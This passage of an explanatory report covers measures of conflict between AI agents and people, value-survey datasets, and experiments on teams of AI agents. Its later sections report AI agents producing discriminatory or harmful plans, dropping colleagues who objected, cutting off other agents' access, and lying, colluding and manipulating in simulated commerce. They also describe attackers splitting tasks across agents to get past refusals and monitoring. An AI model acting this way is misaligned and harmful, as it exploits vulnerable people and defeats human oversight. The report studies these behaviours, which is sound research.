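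### Agents that are still learning

In most realistic settings, nobody can write down a table of payoffs, and agents learn by trial and error which actions are rewarded. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates the self-interest level in such settings. The method first trains agents to maximise their own rewards, then makes them share more and more of those rewards. The estimate is the largest *s* at which the group's total reward is not statistically worse than the best measured.

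In one test, seven agents pick apples that regrow more slowly when fewer are left, and never regrow in a patch once it is empty. Selfish agents picked every apple. The group averaged 295 apples with *s* at 0.33 and 540 at 0.29, so Willis and colleagues place the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33. In a second test, apples grow only if an agent cleans a river, and the level was between 0.25 and 0.29. After training with shared rewards, one agent cleaned full-time and received a share of the apples the others picked.

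These numbers look much worse than the server game's 2/3 largely because the group is bigger. An agent that keeps a quarter of its reward and divides the rest equally among six others gives each of them an eighth. Its own apple is still worth twice as much to it as someone else's, the same ratio as in the server game.

A third test was apparently designed as a dilemma, but its incentives didn't set selfish agents against the group. Agents could eat mushrooms that rewarded only themselves or mushrooms that rewarded the whole group. Eating the second kind benefited even selfish agents, because it made more of them grow, and everyone was rewarded when others ate those. Willis and colleagues caution that longer training or more runs might change their estimates.

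Researchers have also adapted the price of anarchy to learning. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) introduces a "price of learning", which measures inefficiency at a given moment, before agents have reached an equilibrium. In the server game, it would start at 4/3 if both agents chose at random and rise to 2 as they learned to defect.

*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) argues that assuming an equilibrium can make a system look worse or better than it is. The paper studies congestion games, in which agents choose between resources, such as roads, that get slower with use. In some of these games, the equilibria that produce the worst-case figure are unstable, and learning agents move away from them. In others, with very many agents that react strongly to delays, behaviour never settles. If delays grow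 with the *p*th power of traffic, the average delay can then reach 2 to the power of *p* times the optimum, far above what the equilibrium analysis predicts.

### Whose welfare counts?

Some markets of AI agents look very efficient by these measures. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which 110 language models bid to answer users' questions. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid, so each model has a reason to bid less than the question is worth to it, and a less suitable model may win. The paper inverts the ratio, so that 100% is best. The theoretical guarantee is only about 63%, but the simulated market reached 99.2%, and 98.8% when the researchers steered it towards bad equilibria.

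Trivedi and colleagues attribute much of this to close competition. When they put one strong generalist model against three weak specialists, the market lost 5.1% of its welfare. Replacing one specialist with a second generalist cut the loss to 0.8%. However, the researchers estimated each model's accuracy and costs from existing data and computed its bids from those, rather than letting the model devise its own.

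Welfare in this market means the bidders' profits plus the auctioneer's revenue. Trivedi and colleagues assume that users pay exactly what an answer is worth to them, so users neither gain nor lose. This assumption can matter a great deal where prices are in dispute, because language-model sellers can sustain prices above the competitive level, as *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports.

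Suppose the two agents in the prisoner's dilemma are shops, and cooperating means keeping prices high. If we count only the shops' payoffs, the best outcome is for both to keep prices high, and the price of anarchy is 2. Now suppose customers gain 2 points from each shop that cuts its price, and we include those gains in the total. Welfare is then 4 if neither shop cuts its price, 5 if one does and 6 if both do. Both shops still cut their prices in equilibrium, but this is now the best outcome, so the price of anarchy falls to 1.

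### Scoring a rule against a value

One can measure whether a rule moves a society in a direction that some value favours, instead of comparing agents with each other. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) describes the world as a set of states and the actions that lead from one to another. A value, such as equality, gives an agent a preference between −1 and 1 for each move between states. A norm, meaning a rule that governs behaviour, changes where actions lead. The norm's alignment with the value is the average preference over all moves on all the paths that the norm allows. A positive average means the norm is aligned with the value, and a negative average means it is misaligned.

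Their example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the server game's payoffs multiplied by three. They compare no tax, a fixed tax of one third, and an incremental tax that takes 0, 3 and 5 from gains of 3, 6 and 9 respectively. On the strictest reading of equality, a state is better if the gap between the players is a smaller fraction of what the richer one has.

Say both players cooperate in the first round, and only the second player defects in the next. The preference is for the second step:

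| Norm | Holdings after round 1 | Holdings after round 2 | Gap as a fraction | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 6, 6 | 6, 15 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| Fixed tax | 4, 4 | 4, 10 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| Incremental tax | 3, 3 | 3, 7 | 0.57 | −0.57 |

The fixed tax shrinks both players' holdings in proportion, so it doesn't make them more equal in this sense. Sierra and colleagues ran 20,000 ten-round simulations of each of several set-ups. When one player always took the same action and the other chose at random, the incremental tax was best aligned with strict equality. An agent that always cooperated and cared only about its own gains did best with no tax. When both players chose at random, no norm did better than the others.

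Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that treating all steps as equally likely is unrealistic, and the result here depends on that assumption. Self-interested players would defect in every round under all three norms and end up equal each time, so strict equality would not favor any of the norms.

The incremental tax also shows how a measure based on payoffs can improve for a bad reason. After the tax, the players get 3 points each if both cooperate or both defect, and a total of 4 if only one defects. The price of anarchy drops from 2 to 1 because the tax removes the benefit of cooperating. If the population includes someone who receives the tax, the price of anarchy is 2 again.

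Sierra and colleagues take the preferences as given, but *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to learn both what a value means in a particular setting and how much weight each agent gives it.

### What each measure needs

| Measure | What an analyst must supply | Assumption about behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment score | Each agent's goals and importance weights, and a conflict value for each pair of goals | None |
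| Price of anarchy | Every agent's payoff for every combination of actions, in comparable units | Agents reach a Nash equilibrium |
| Selfishness level | The same | Agents keep to a best outcome once it is stable |
| Self-interest level | The same, with rewards that agents can transfer | Agents take an action that is best whatever others do |
| Common-interest and zero-sum split | The same, for two agents | None |
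| Alignment of a norm with a value | A model of the world, the norm's effects, and preferences between states | All steps are equally likely |

The misalignment score needs less information than a table of payoffs. For ten agents, it takes at most 45 conflict values per problem area, plus the weights. If the same agents had only two possible actions each, a payoff table would list ten payoffs for each of 1,024 combinations of actions.

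Payoffs can reveal conflict that the misalignment score misses when one side doesn't care. Suppose a car gains 1 point by driving fast and a pedestrian loses 10 as a result. Social welfare still includes the pedestrian's loss, even if the car is indifferent. The selfishness level is 1/9, because the car gains 1 point and the group loses 9. If the pedestrian lost only 2 points, the selfishness level would be 1. The more dangerous case gets the lower number because less concern for others would be enough to slow the car down. The selfishness level is therefore a poor measure of harm, though it may be a good guide to how strong a remedy has to be.

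The selfishness level requires payoffs in comparable units, and this requirement is hard to meet. If an analyst records A's payoffs in the server game in units one third the size, A's numbers triple and B's stay the same. The highest total is now 9, when A defects and B cooperates, and the selfishness level falls from 1 to 0.2, even though neither agent's situation has changed. Monetary payoffs have an obvious common unit, but a pedestrian's safety and a passenger's time do not. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects more generally that describing what people want with utility numbers neglects the possibility that some values have no common scale. The same objection applies to the conflict values and weights in the misalignment score, which also put very different concerns on one scale.

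An analyst also cannot work out all the payoffs by watching what agents choose. In the server game, an agent always gains 1 point by defecting. The same is true in a common-interest game where each defection gives both agents 1 point, and in a zero-sum game where each defection takes 1 point from the other agent and gives it to the defector. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) describes a class of games that are equivalent in this way to both a common-interest game and a zero-sum game. Self-interested agents would defect in all three games, so only information about how each agent's action affects the other would show whether they were in conflict.

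## Where would the data for a real population come from?

The misalignment score requires less information than a table of payoffs, but nobody appears to have collected that information for a real population. Kierans and colleagues relied largely on their own estimates in their two case studies. They suggest that governments could require new AI models to reach certain scores. This would take real data on who belongs to the population, what people want and how much they care, what the AI agents want, and how strongly each pair of goals conflicts.

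### Who is in the population?

Dönmez and Falenska found that many alignment papers don't define whose judgments count, but survey researchers have to decide this before they start. The Integrated Values Survey combines two long-running surveys of people's values. It covers 156,658 people in 92 countries, and its national samples are meant to be representative.

Datasets for training AI models are often less balanced. They usually record which of several AI responses a person prefers. One of the most varied is PRISM, from 2024, which has 1,500 participants from 75 countries. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) points out that over 40% of them came from the United States or Britain, which have about 5% of the world's people. Both people come from those two countries in at least 16% of random pairs from PRISM, compared with about 0.25% of random pairs from the whole world.

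Some people are hard to reach. Agarwal and colleagues wanted people in five countries to judge their models' responses, but the recruitment site had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They also compared the models with national scores from the GLOBE study, whose respondents were middle managers. Even a balanced sample can include too few people from small groups. Agarwal and colleagues used 100 people per country, so a 3% minority would have about three members in the sample.

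There is no census of AI agents. A company's logs might show how many copies of a model were running, but an analyst would still have to decide whether to count copies, conversations or models. Counting every copy separately can make the score much lower, as with the shopping recommender.

### What people want, and how much they care

Surveys can supply goals, much as polls and votes supplied the stances for contention. For example, the Integrated Values Survey asks people how important family, work and leisure are to them, and an analyst could convert the answers into weights from 0 to 1. Not every answer expresses a goal, though. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the survey's questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 about what people ought to do. They dropped questions about how the world is, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal habits, such as attending religious services.

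Choices between AI responses are closer to how people use AI, but they can reveal only the preferences that the options allow. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose one of four responses to each. The researchers had selected three of the four to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. People's choices varied widely within every country.

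The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, almost all the responses leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preference scores. If someone tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss" and would like a religious reply, a dataset built from these models' usual responses may not offer one. In that case, the dataset will record only which secular reply the person preferred.

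Zhang and colleagues found that asking one model for four responses that represent diverse values raised the share of sets with at least one traditional response from 15% to 60%. They used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset.

Agarwal and colleagues started from survey answers instead, using language models to turn each person's answers into invented dilemmas. Each dilemma came with a response that the person would supposedly prefer and one that they would supposedly reject. To check the data, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which of five countries a respondent came from. It was right 89% of the time with the original survey answers and 78% with the synthetic data, so the synthetic data kept much of the difference between countries. But the respondents never saw these dilemmas, and the models may have added assumptions that weren't in the survey answers.

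| Dataset | People | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Values Survey | 156,658 in 92 countries | Answers to survey questions |
| PRISM | 1,500 in 75 countries | 27,172 comparisons of AI responses, 1% of them not in English |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 in 5 countries | 233,319 comparisons of AI responses, 66% of them not in English |
| PLURAL | 2,000 survey respondents in 20 countries | About 500,000 synthetic preferences |

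Pooling comparisons can hide what kind of disagreement a population has. Suppose a town is choosing between a large, a medium and a small car-free zone. Half the residents prefer them in that order and half in the reverse order, so every pair of options splits the town evenly. Every pair would also split evenly if all the residents answered at random. But in the first case there are two firm blocs, with the medium zone as an obvious compromise, while in the second nobody has a settled view. Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* that many measures of disagreement need information about at least three options at once. Asking people for full rankings provides this information.

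What people say they want can also differ from what they choose. For example, a parent might resolve to save money and then buy ornaments. In an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation, Kierans accepts that goals and preferences don't always fully reflect what people want. An analyst with both a survey of the parent's intentions and a log of their purchases has to decide which one shows the goal.

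Goals also change, sometimes because of the AI system itself. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, notes that AI agents may shape human values as well as act on them. If a shop surveyed its customers before and after introducing a recommender, misalignment could fall because the recommender had adapted to the customers or because they had adapted to it.

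### What an AI agent wants

In the same article, Kierans writes that learning the goals of AI agents is much harder than learning people's, because the inner workings of large language models are difficult to interpret. An analyst can look at an agent's instructions, its developer's documents and its behaviour.

Instructions are enough in simple cases. Anyone who read Anthropic's instructions to the three copies of Claude could see that the instructions conflicted. But instructions often leave a lot out, and a model may not follow its developer's specification.

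Researchers can observe a model's behaviour by giving it dilemmas and seeing what it recommends. Agarwal and colleagues used a test with 900 dilemmas, such as whether a company should give bonuses for merit or pay everyone the same. Another model scores the responses on nine cultural dimensions. The researchers preferred this to asking a model about its values directly, because its answers could differ from its behaviour. But the test shows only what a model recommends in writing, and an agent with access to a bank account might act differently.

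### Comparing a model's answers with a group's

Many studies measure how closely a model's answers to survey questions resemble those of a group of people, without addressing the model's goals. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) started this line of work by comparing models with demographic groups in the United States. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023) extended it to other countries.

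For a question whose options form a scale, the alignment score that Santurkar and colleagues introduced is

1 − W/(N − 1)

where N is the number of options and W is the Wasserstein distance. This is the average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move to turn one set of shares into the other. Suppose everyone in a country chooses "strongly agree" on a four-point scale. A model that always chooses "agree" is one step away and scores 0.67, while one that always chooses "strongly disagree" scores 0. The overall score is the average over all questions.

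*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared eight models with people in 66 countries on 144 questions from the World Values Survey. GPT-5 had the highest average score, at 0.86. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.90 with the United States but only 0.79 with Egypt and Myanmar.

The language of the questions also affected the scores. Across the eight models, the average score with China rose from 0.81 to 0.84 when the researchers asked in Chinese instead of English. Durmus and colleagues had found that translating questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring Claude closer to speakers of those languages. The two studies used different models and different ways of reading their answers, and either difference could explain the discrepancy. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) cites other studies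 that found models' answers also depend on the order and labels of the options.

A high score can be misleading. Liu and colleagues were surprised by how well DeepSeek-R1 matched Mongolia, and suggested that it might have learned about the country indirectly, for example from regional media. A year later, *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) found that Mongolia was the second-best match among 66 countries and regions for another model, OLMo, which had seen almost no Mongolian text. The paper attributes this to the Mongolian responses being spread almost evenly over the options. The percentages that models give tend to be spread out too, so a model can come close to Mongolia without knowing anything about it.

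Those percentages may also differ from how the model itself would answer. Liu and colleagues asked three models to predict what percentage of people in each country would choose each answer. They then had the models respond as a typical member of that country and measured the probability they assigned to each answer. The most likely answer differed between the two methods on 37% of questions, so a model can describe a group well without answering like it. For an agent that will act in the population, the answers it gives matter more than its predictions about others.

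Grief-Albert and colleagues found a similar gap using 59 economics questions from a 2019 American survey. They compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with versions trained further as assistants. The assistants were generally better at estimating how the public had answered, but the base models were better at answering like members of the public.

The researchers measured error by total variation distance, the smallest share of answers that would have to change to give two sets of answers the same distribution. When the largest assistant model played individual respondents, its error was 0.43. Assuming every option was equally popular would have given an error of 0.27. The models had trained on text from as late as 2024 or 2025, so some of the error may reflect changes in public opinion since the survey.

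*Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about filling gaps in a survey with simulated people. It compared models with hundreds of demographic groups on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. The median accuracy for individual groups was about 0.83 out of 1. A separate score measured whether the models reproduced which groups were similar and which were far apart, and its median was only about 0.06. An analyst who relied on such simulations could get each group's answers roughly right and still misidentify which groups are in conflict.

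When da Silva and colleagues trained models on Mexican survey responses, the models moved closer to the average Mexican answer but became no better at reproducing the differences among Mexicans.

### Matching a group or agreeing with its members

Even a perfect match with a group doesn't minimise disagreement with its members. Suppose two equally sized groups answer a question with three options. In group A, 70% choose the first option, 20% the second and 10% the third. In group B, the shares are 10%, 20% and 70%, so the pooled shares are 40%, 20% and 40%.

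A model that answers 70/20/10 is at a total variation distance of 0 from A, 0.6 from B and 0.3 from the pooled population. If it answers a random member of A, the two agree when both choose the first option, both the second or both the third. The probability of this is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54

so they disagree 46% of the time. A model that always gives A's majority answer disagrees with a random member of A only 30% of the time, although it is at a distance of 0.3 from the group.

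| Model's answers | Distance from A | Distance from everyone | Disagreement with a member of A | Disagreement with a member of B | Disagreement with anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/20/10, matching A | 0 | 0.3 | 46% | 82% | 64% |
| 40/20/40, matching everyone | 0.3 | 0 | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Always the first option | 0.3 | 0.6 | 30% | 90% | 60% |

The chance that the model agrees with a random member of a group is the average of the shares of the group that hold each answer, weighted by how often the model gives that answer. This chance is highest when the model always gives the most popular answer. A model that gives each answer as often as group A does will disagree with the group's members as often as they disagree with one another. A developer who wanted to minimise conflict would have the model always give the majority answer, and 30% of group A would never hear their own view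 from it.

Matching a population's opinions has its own drawbacks. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that a model which samples from those opinions loses their variety within any single conversation. Its example is a model that confidently tells about one user in ten that the Earth is flat. The paper considers it more rational for a model to combine the relevant positions in one response.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) separates three aims that researchers often confuse. If someone asks whether a city should have more car-free streets, a model could set out the main views, answer from a perspective the user specifies, or give each answer as often as residents do. A model can do one of these well and still do the others badly.

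They also show that errors can cancel out. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group favour an option, and a model reverses the two figures. The model matches the pooled population perfectly but is at a distance of 0.6 from each group.

The choice between matching and minimising conflict matters most when no answer has broad support. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports that 56.8% of the cases in GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of survey answers from many countries, have no clear majority. In one example, only 30% of people chose the most popular answer, so a model that always gave it would disagree with the other 70%.

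### How strongly do two goals conflict?

So far, any two different answers have counted as a full conflict. If the options form a scale, an analyst could instead give neighbouring options a conflict value of 0.5 and the two extremes a value of 1. Across groups A and B together, a model that always chooses the middle option would then have an average conflict of 0.40, and one that always chooses the first option would have 0.50. When every difference counted as a full conflict, the middle option was the worst choice, because 80% of people disagreed with it. The best answer for the population therefore depends on the conflict values, which the survey does not supply.

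People don't judge disagreement only by the distance between two answers, which is an obvious candidate for a conflict value. In *Disagreement Judgments Capture More than Differences in Beliefs*, Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo asked 238 American adults to rate three statements about science, religion, morality or politics from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Participants then saw ratings attributed to 12 other people and said how much they disagreed with each.

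The researchers compared how well statistical models of these judgments predicted data the models had not been fitted to. Larger gaps went with stronger disagreement. But predictions improved a lot when a model also included how extreme the participant's own view was, and a little more when it included whether the other person's view was more extreme on the same side. Extreme views pushed participants' judgments towards total agreement or total disagreement. Including extremity also improved predictions of whether participants saw the other person as cold, incompetent or biased.

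This is awkward for a symmetric conflict value. Someone at 95 and someone at 60 are 35 points apart, but each may perceive a different amount of disagreement. The study is a limited guide to conflict values because its participants were Americans recruited online, they judged strangers from a single number, and the statements were about beliefs more than goals.

Disagreement is also different from conflict. Two neighbours can disagree about religion all their lives without getting in each other's way, while drivers who give identical answers about how much they want a parking space are in conflict if only one is left. To estimate conflict values, an analyst would need to ask whether both goals can succeed in the same situation, or observe what happens when people pursue them.

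### What a first estimate could use

Community Alignment may be the easiest place to start, because at least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 requests. An analyst could treat each request as a problem area and each person's preferred response as a goal. If every weight and conflict value is set to 1 and ten people split 4, 3, 2 and 1 over the four responses, the misalignment score is 0.78.

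An analyst could also add an AI model to this population. For the first message in each conversation, one of the four options was the default response of Meta's Llama model, and the analyst could treat that response as Llama's goal. If three of the ten people preferred it, Llama would disagree with the other seven.

The dataset still lacks importance weights. Annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing, and these explanations might show who felt strongly, but someone would have to turn them into numbers. Conflict values would depend on how people use the model. Two pupils who prefer different responses aren't in conflict if each has a personal chatbot, but they are if their school has to choose one chatbot for everyone.

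## Does a team of aligned AI agents stay aligned?

A company can give a task to one AI agent or to a team of agents with different roles. If the underlying model follows a behaviour specification, a team might follow it at least as well as a single agent, because the members can catch each other's mistakes. Shen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested this by giving the same tasks to single agents and to AI organisations built from the same model.

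### Twelve tasks in which misconduct pays

Ten of the tasks are requests for business proposals. The researchers based each one on a real case in which a US federal agency acted against alleged misconduct. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% within 18 months. The bank mentions that its most profitable customers include poorer households and some minority groups, who often extend their loans or pay late fees. This request is based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle claims of lending discrimination.

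In an AI organisation, managers, specialists and interns email each other, and a communication director writes the proposal. A single agent gets a list of the roles and simulates a discussion among them before writing. Seven language models from different developers then give each proposal two grades from 1 to 7, one for business value and one for ethics. The ethics rubric has eight criteria adapted from Claude's constitution, on topics such as discrimination, cruelty, privacy and access to health care. A high ethics score means that a proposal avoids these harms, which is only part of what the constitution requires.

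The other two tasks are software projects. A project manager divides the work among coding agents, who approve each other's code. In one, they build a program that picks 50 news articles from a dataset to attract as many views as possible. The researchers gave fake news in the dataset more views on average. In the other, the agents build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one, so a program can save money by missing cases. The researchers ran each program on new data and counted the fake articles or missed cases, so the scores don't depend on a grader's opinion.

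All 12 tasks set the business goal against ethics. The business score depends partly on whether a proposal sticks to the client's problem instead of switching to an easier or more ethical one, so an agent that refuses almost automatically scores low. The experiment therefore shows how single agents and teams handle this conflict, but not how often it would arise in ordinary work.

### Higher business scores, lower ethics scores

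With Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, AI organisations scored higher than single agents on business goals but lower on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, the organisations' average ethics score was 2.92 points lower than the single agents' on a 1–7 scale.

Some of this gap comes from refusals, because single agents refused more often and refusals got nearly perfect ethics scores. In the bank case, a single agent refused to target vulnerable people and proposed clearer loans and financial education instead. It scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. When Shen and colleagues excluded all refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points, so refusals explain a little over a fifth of the original gap.

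An AI organisation's plan for the same bank scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics. The plan was to find postcodes with household incomes below $45,000, sell people there loans that would lead them to refinance, and keep paperwork to defend the scheme to regulators.

The graders were AI models, which might reward cautious wording. As a check, people recruited online rated 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a single agent or a team had written them. They were told to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, and to give no credit for careful language. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the AI graders gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. The gap was somewhat smaller with human raters, but still large. Only one person rated each proposal, so there is no way to tell how much the raters would have agreed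 with each other.

The software teams showed the same pattern. Their news programs got more views than those of single agents but recommended more misinformation, and their sepsis programs cost less but missed more cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' ethics scores were about 0.14 lower on news and 0.15 lower on sepsis.

Shen and colleagues also tested the agents with instructions to ignore ethics. In the consultancy tasks, single agents refused more often under these instructions, and the gap between them and the organisations widened. Single agents also refused to write sepsis programs that would send patients home in mortal danger, while the teams were more willing to write them. On news, however, the single agents complied and did about as badly as the teams.

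### Why did the teams do worse?

Shen and colleagues identify two causes from the transcripts. One is that a manager who splits up a job gives each agent a narrow problem and often leaves out the ethical limits on the whole job. In the consultancies, agents with broad roles raised concerns about the proposals, while agents who searched the web or made financial projections mostly just did their part.

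One pair of news programs shows how this can happen. The task set a limit of 5% misinformation. The single agent ranked articles by

engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk)

so an article that was certainly false lost 70% of its score. Even so, 20% of its 50 recommendations were misinformation. In the team, one agent wrote documentation that promised to minimise misinformation, although it gave the limit as 20%. Another agent wrote the code, which ranked articles by

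0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

and put the highest scores first. With a confidence of 0.8, an article with a misinformation score of 0.9 would get 0.87, while one with a misinformation score of 0.1 would get 0.31. The result was 88% misinformation and 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent.

The team's formula would make sense in a tool that shows moderators the most suspicious articles first, and the documentation describes the program as both a misinformation detector and a content recommender. The agents may have mixed up the two jobs without any of them deciding to spread fake news. In that case, the team departed from the specification because its agents failed to coordinate.

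The other cause is that concerns don't spread. When consultancy agents objected, their colleagues didn't reply and left them off later emails. A team can carry on without the members who refuse, whereas a project run by a single agent ends if that agent refuses. Some agents who saw a problem added a caveat instead of objecting, which is how the bank's plan came to include paperwork for regulators. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the code. One reviewer had written a fairly balanced ranking method itself, but approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation without mentioning the contradiction.

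These explanations are less certain than the gap itself because they come mainly from reading transcripts, and one result fits them poorly. The researchers built 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, varying the mix of specialists and generalists and the patterns of communication. Organisational structure made little difference overall, whereas teams made up mostly of specialists should have done clearly worse if narrow roles were the main problem. The share of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered more. Adding even a few such agents to a well-behaved team lowered its ethics score without a matching gain for the client.

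Outside the laboratory, attackers have split up tasks on purpose. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, whose operators distributed harmful work across a system of agents. Dividing the work got it past both the models' refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. It had a similar effect in the consultancy experiment, although the managers there did not intend it.

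### Do newer models close the gap?

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model whose developers had tested it for safety as an agent. The table shows how much teams differed from single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
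| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

In consultancy and sepsis treatment, the average ethics gap almost disappeared, and so did the business advantage. The consultancy gap shrank to about 0.3 points on the original 1–7 scale. Single agents scored about the same with both models, so the improvement came from the teams. However, a few Opus 4.5 organisations still produced proposals with very low ethics scores in the tasks about a car plant and an election.

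On news, replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of single agents and teams by the same amount, 0.213. A team of Opus 4.5 agents scored about 0.07 higher than one Opus 4.1 agent, but still about 0.14 lower than one Opus 4.5 agent. A company using Opus 4.5 would therefore still recommend less misinformation with one agent than with a team.

The researchers found large gaps between single agents and teams with Claude Sonnet 4, but no consistent gap with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1's single agents already scored low on ethics, so its teams had little room to score lower. GPT-5 mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so its organisations struggled to work at all. When the researchers graded GPT models against OpenAI's own specification, single agents and teams scored differently in only some scenarios, such as the bank case, where the gap was 1.4 points. It is unclear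 whether OpenAI trained these models to follow that document. Shen and colleagues therefore claim only that a model can follow its specification when working alone and stop doing so in a team.

All these models date from 2025, and the evidence on newer ones is about different questions. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led and the other 999 helped. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from an earlier proof, but no advice on how to organise themselves. Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions.

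Splitting up the work was much safer here than in the consultancies. A computer checks every step of a formal proof, and the whole proof is correct if its parts are correct and fit together. But a list of postcodes, a table of fees and a marketing budget can each look harmless and together make a lending plan discriminatory. The agents also had no client who would profit from misconduct. The experiment shows that a very large team can do ambitious work under outside controls, but it is weak evidence about how the team would behave in the bank's case.

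Other failures have continued in Anthropic's own teams, which range from a few agents to thousands. Anthropic's *The political economy of multi-agent governance* (2026) examines five ways a group can fail even when each member acts sensibly, such as overusing a shared resource or leaving the work to others. The company had seen four of the five in its internal systems. These observations don't show whether the gap in ethics remains, because a team can waste its computing budget in one of these ways without breaking its behaviour specification.

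Newer models can also recognise that an action is questionable and take it anyway. 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！Anthropic：一个AI安全，一群AI未必* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers Anthropic's experiment with the three programming languages, where the agents, unlike the consultants, had incompatible tasks. In the reasoning it quotes, an agent running Mythos Preview noted that cutting off the others' access was aggressive and might harm real colleagues, but argued that all three would otherwise overwrite each other's work forever.

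### Agents that compete for separate principals

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) looks at conflicting goals over a much longer period. It analyses emails from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which AI agents, usually four, run rival vending-machine businesses at the same location. Each agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day in fees, and tries to make as much profit as possible in a simulated year. It can set prices, buy stock, email its rivals, and send them money or products. Its instructions are to run the business profitably, and they don't mention honesty or collusion.

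The researchers collected 2,583 emails that agents sent each other in 20 of these simulated years, which involved 13 models from several developers. They called an email misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion on prices or customers, or a threat. In one email, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 invited a rival to charge $2.50 for snacks and $3 for water because low prices were reducing everyone's profits. The researchers did not count an agent as misaligned for matching a rival's price on its own or joining a rival in a bulk order from a supplier.

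By this definition, 12.6% of the emails were misaligned, and every simulated year had some. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims and about 21% involved collusion.

An email was more likely to be misaligned if the recipient had recently sent the writer a misaligned one. The odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high when there was at least one such email among the previous five. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an email with a 12% chance of being misaligned would go up to about 18%. Some agents may write more misaligned emails and get more in return, but the odds were still 1.42 times as high when Li and colleagues compared each agent with its own usual behaviour. They can't rule out that something else, such as a dispute over a payment, led both sides to write misaligned emails.

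Low stock raised the odds of a misaligned email by a factor of 1.58. An agent that is running out of products depends more on its rivals and has more reason to mislead them, but it may also be too busy to check its facts. Falling revenue had no clear effect, although the researchers could test this on only 196 emails. The odds of a misaligned email fell by about 10% every 30 days, although the researchers had expected conduct to get worse over the year as the agents lost track of events and had less future business to protect.

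Li and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.07) between how capable a model was and the share of its emails that were misaligned. They measured capability by ranking 12 of the models by how much money each made when it ran a business alone. With only 12 models, a correlation has to be around 0.6 to reach statistical significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. Stronger models also did not single out weaker ones. The share of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across individual models, and models from the same developer often differed widely.

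### Were the agents lying?

An agent can make a false claim without meaning to mislead. Li and colleagues had another AI model read summaries of the reasoning that the agents produced before sending their emails. The model found no clear intent to mislead behind any of the 131 false claims it could examine. Among the other misaligned emails, mostly collusion and manipulation, it found intent in 33 of 87. It also found 69 emails that had looked harmless but in which the agent's reasoning showed it was misrepresenting something. These counts are probably too low, since a summary can leave out part of an agent's reasoning.

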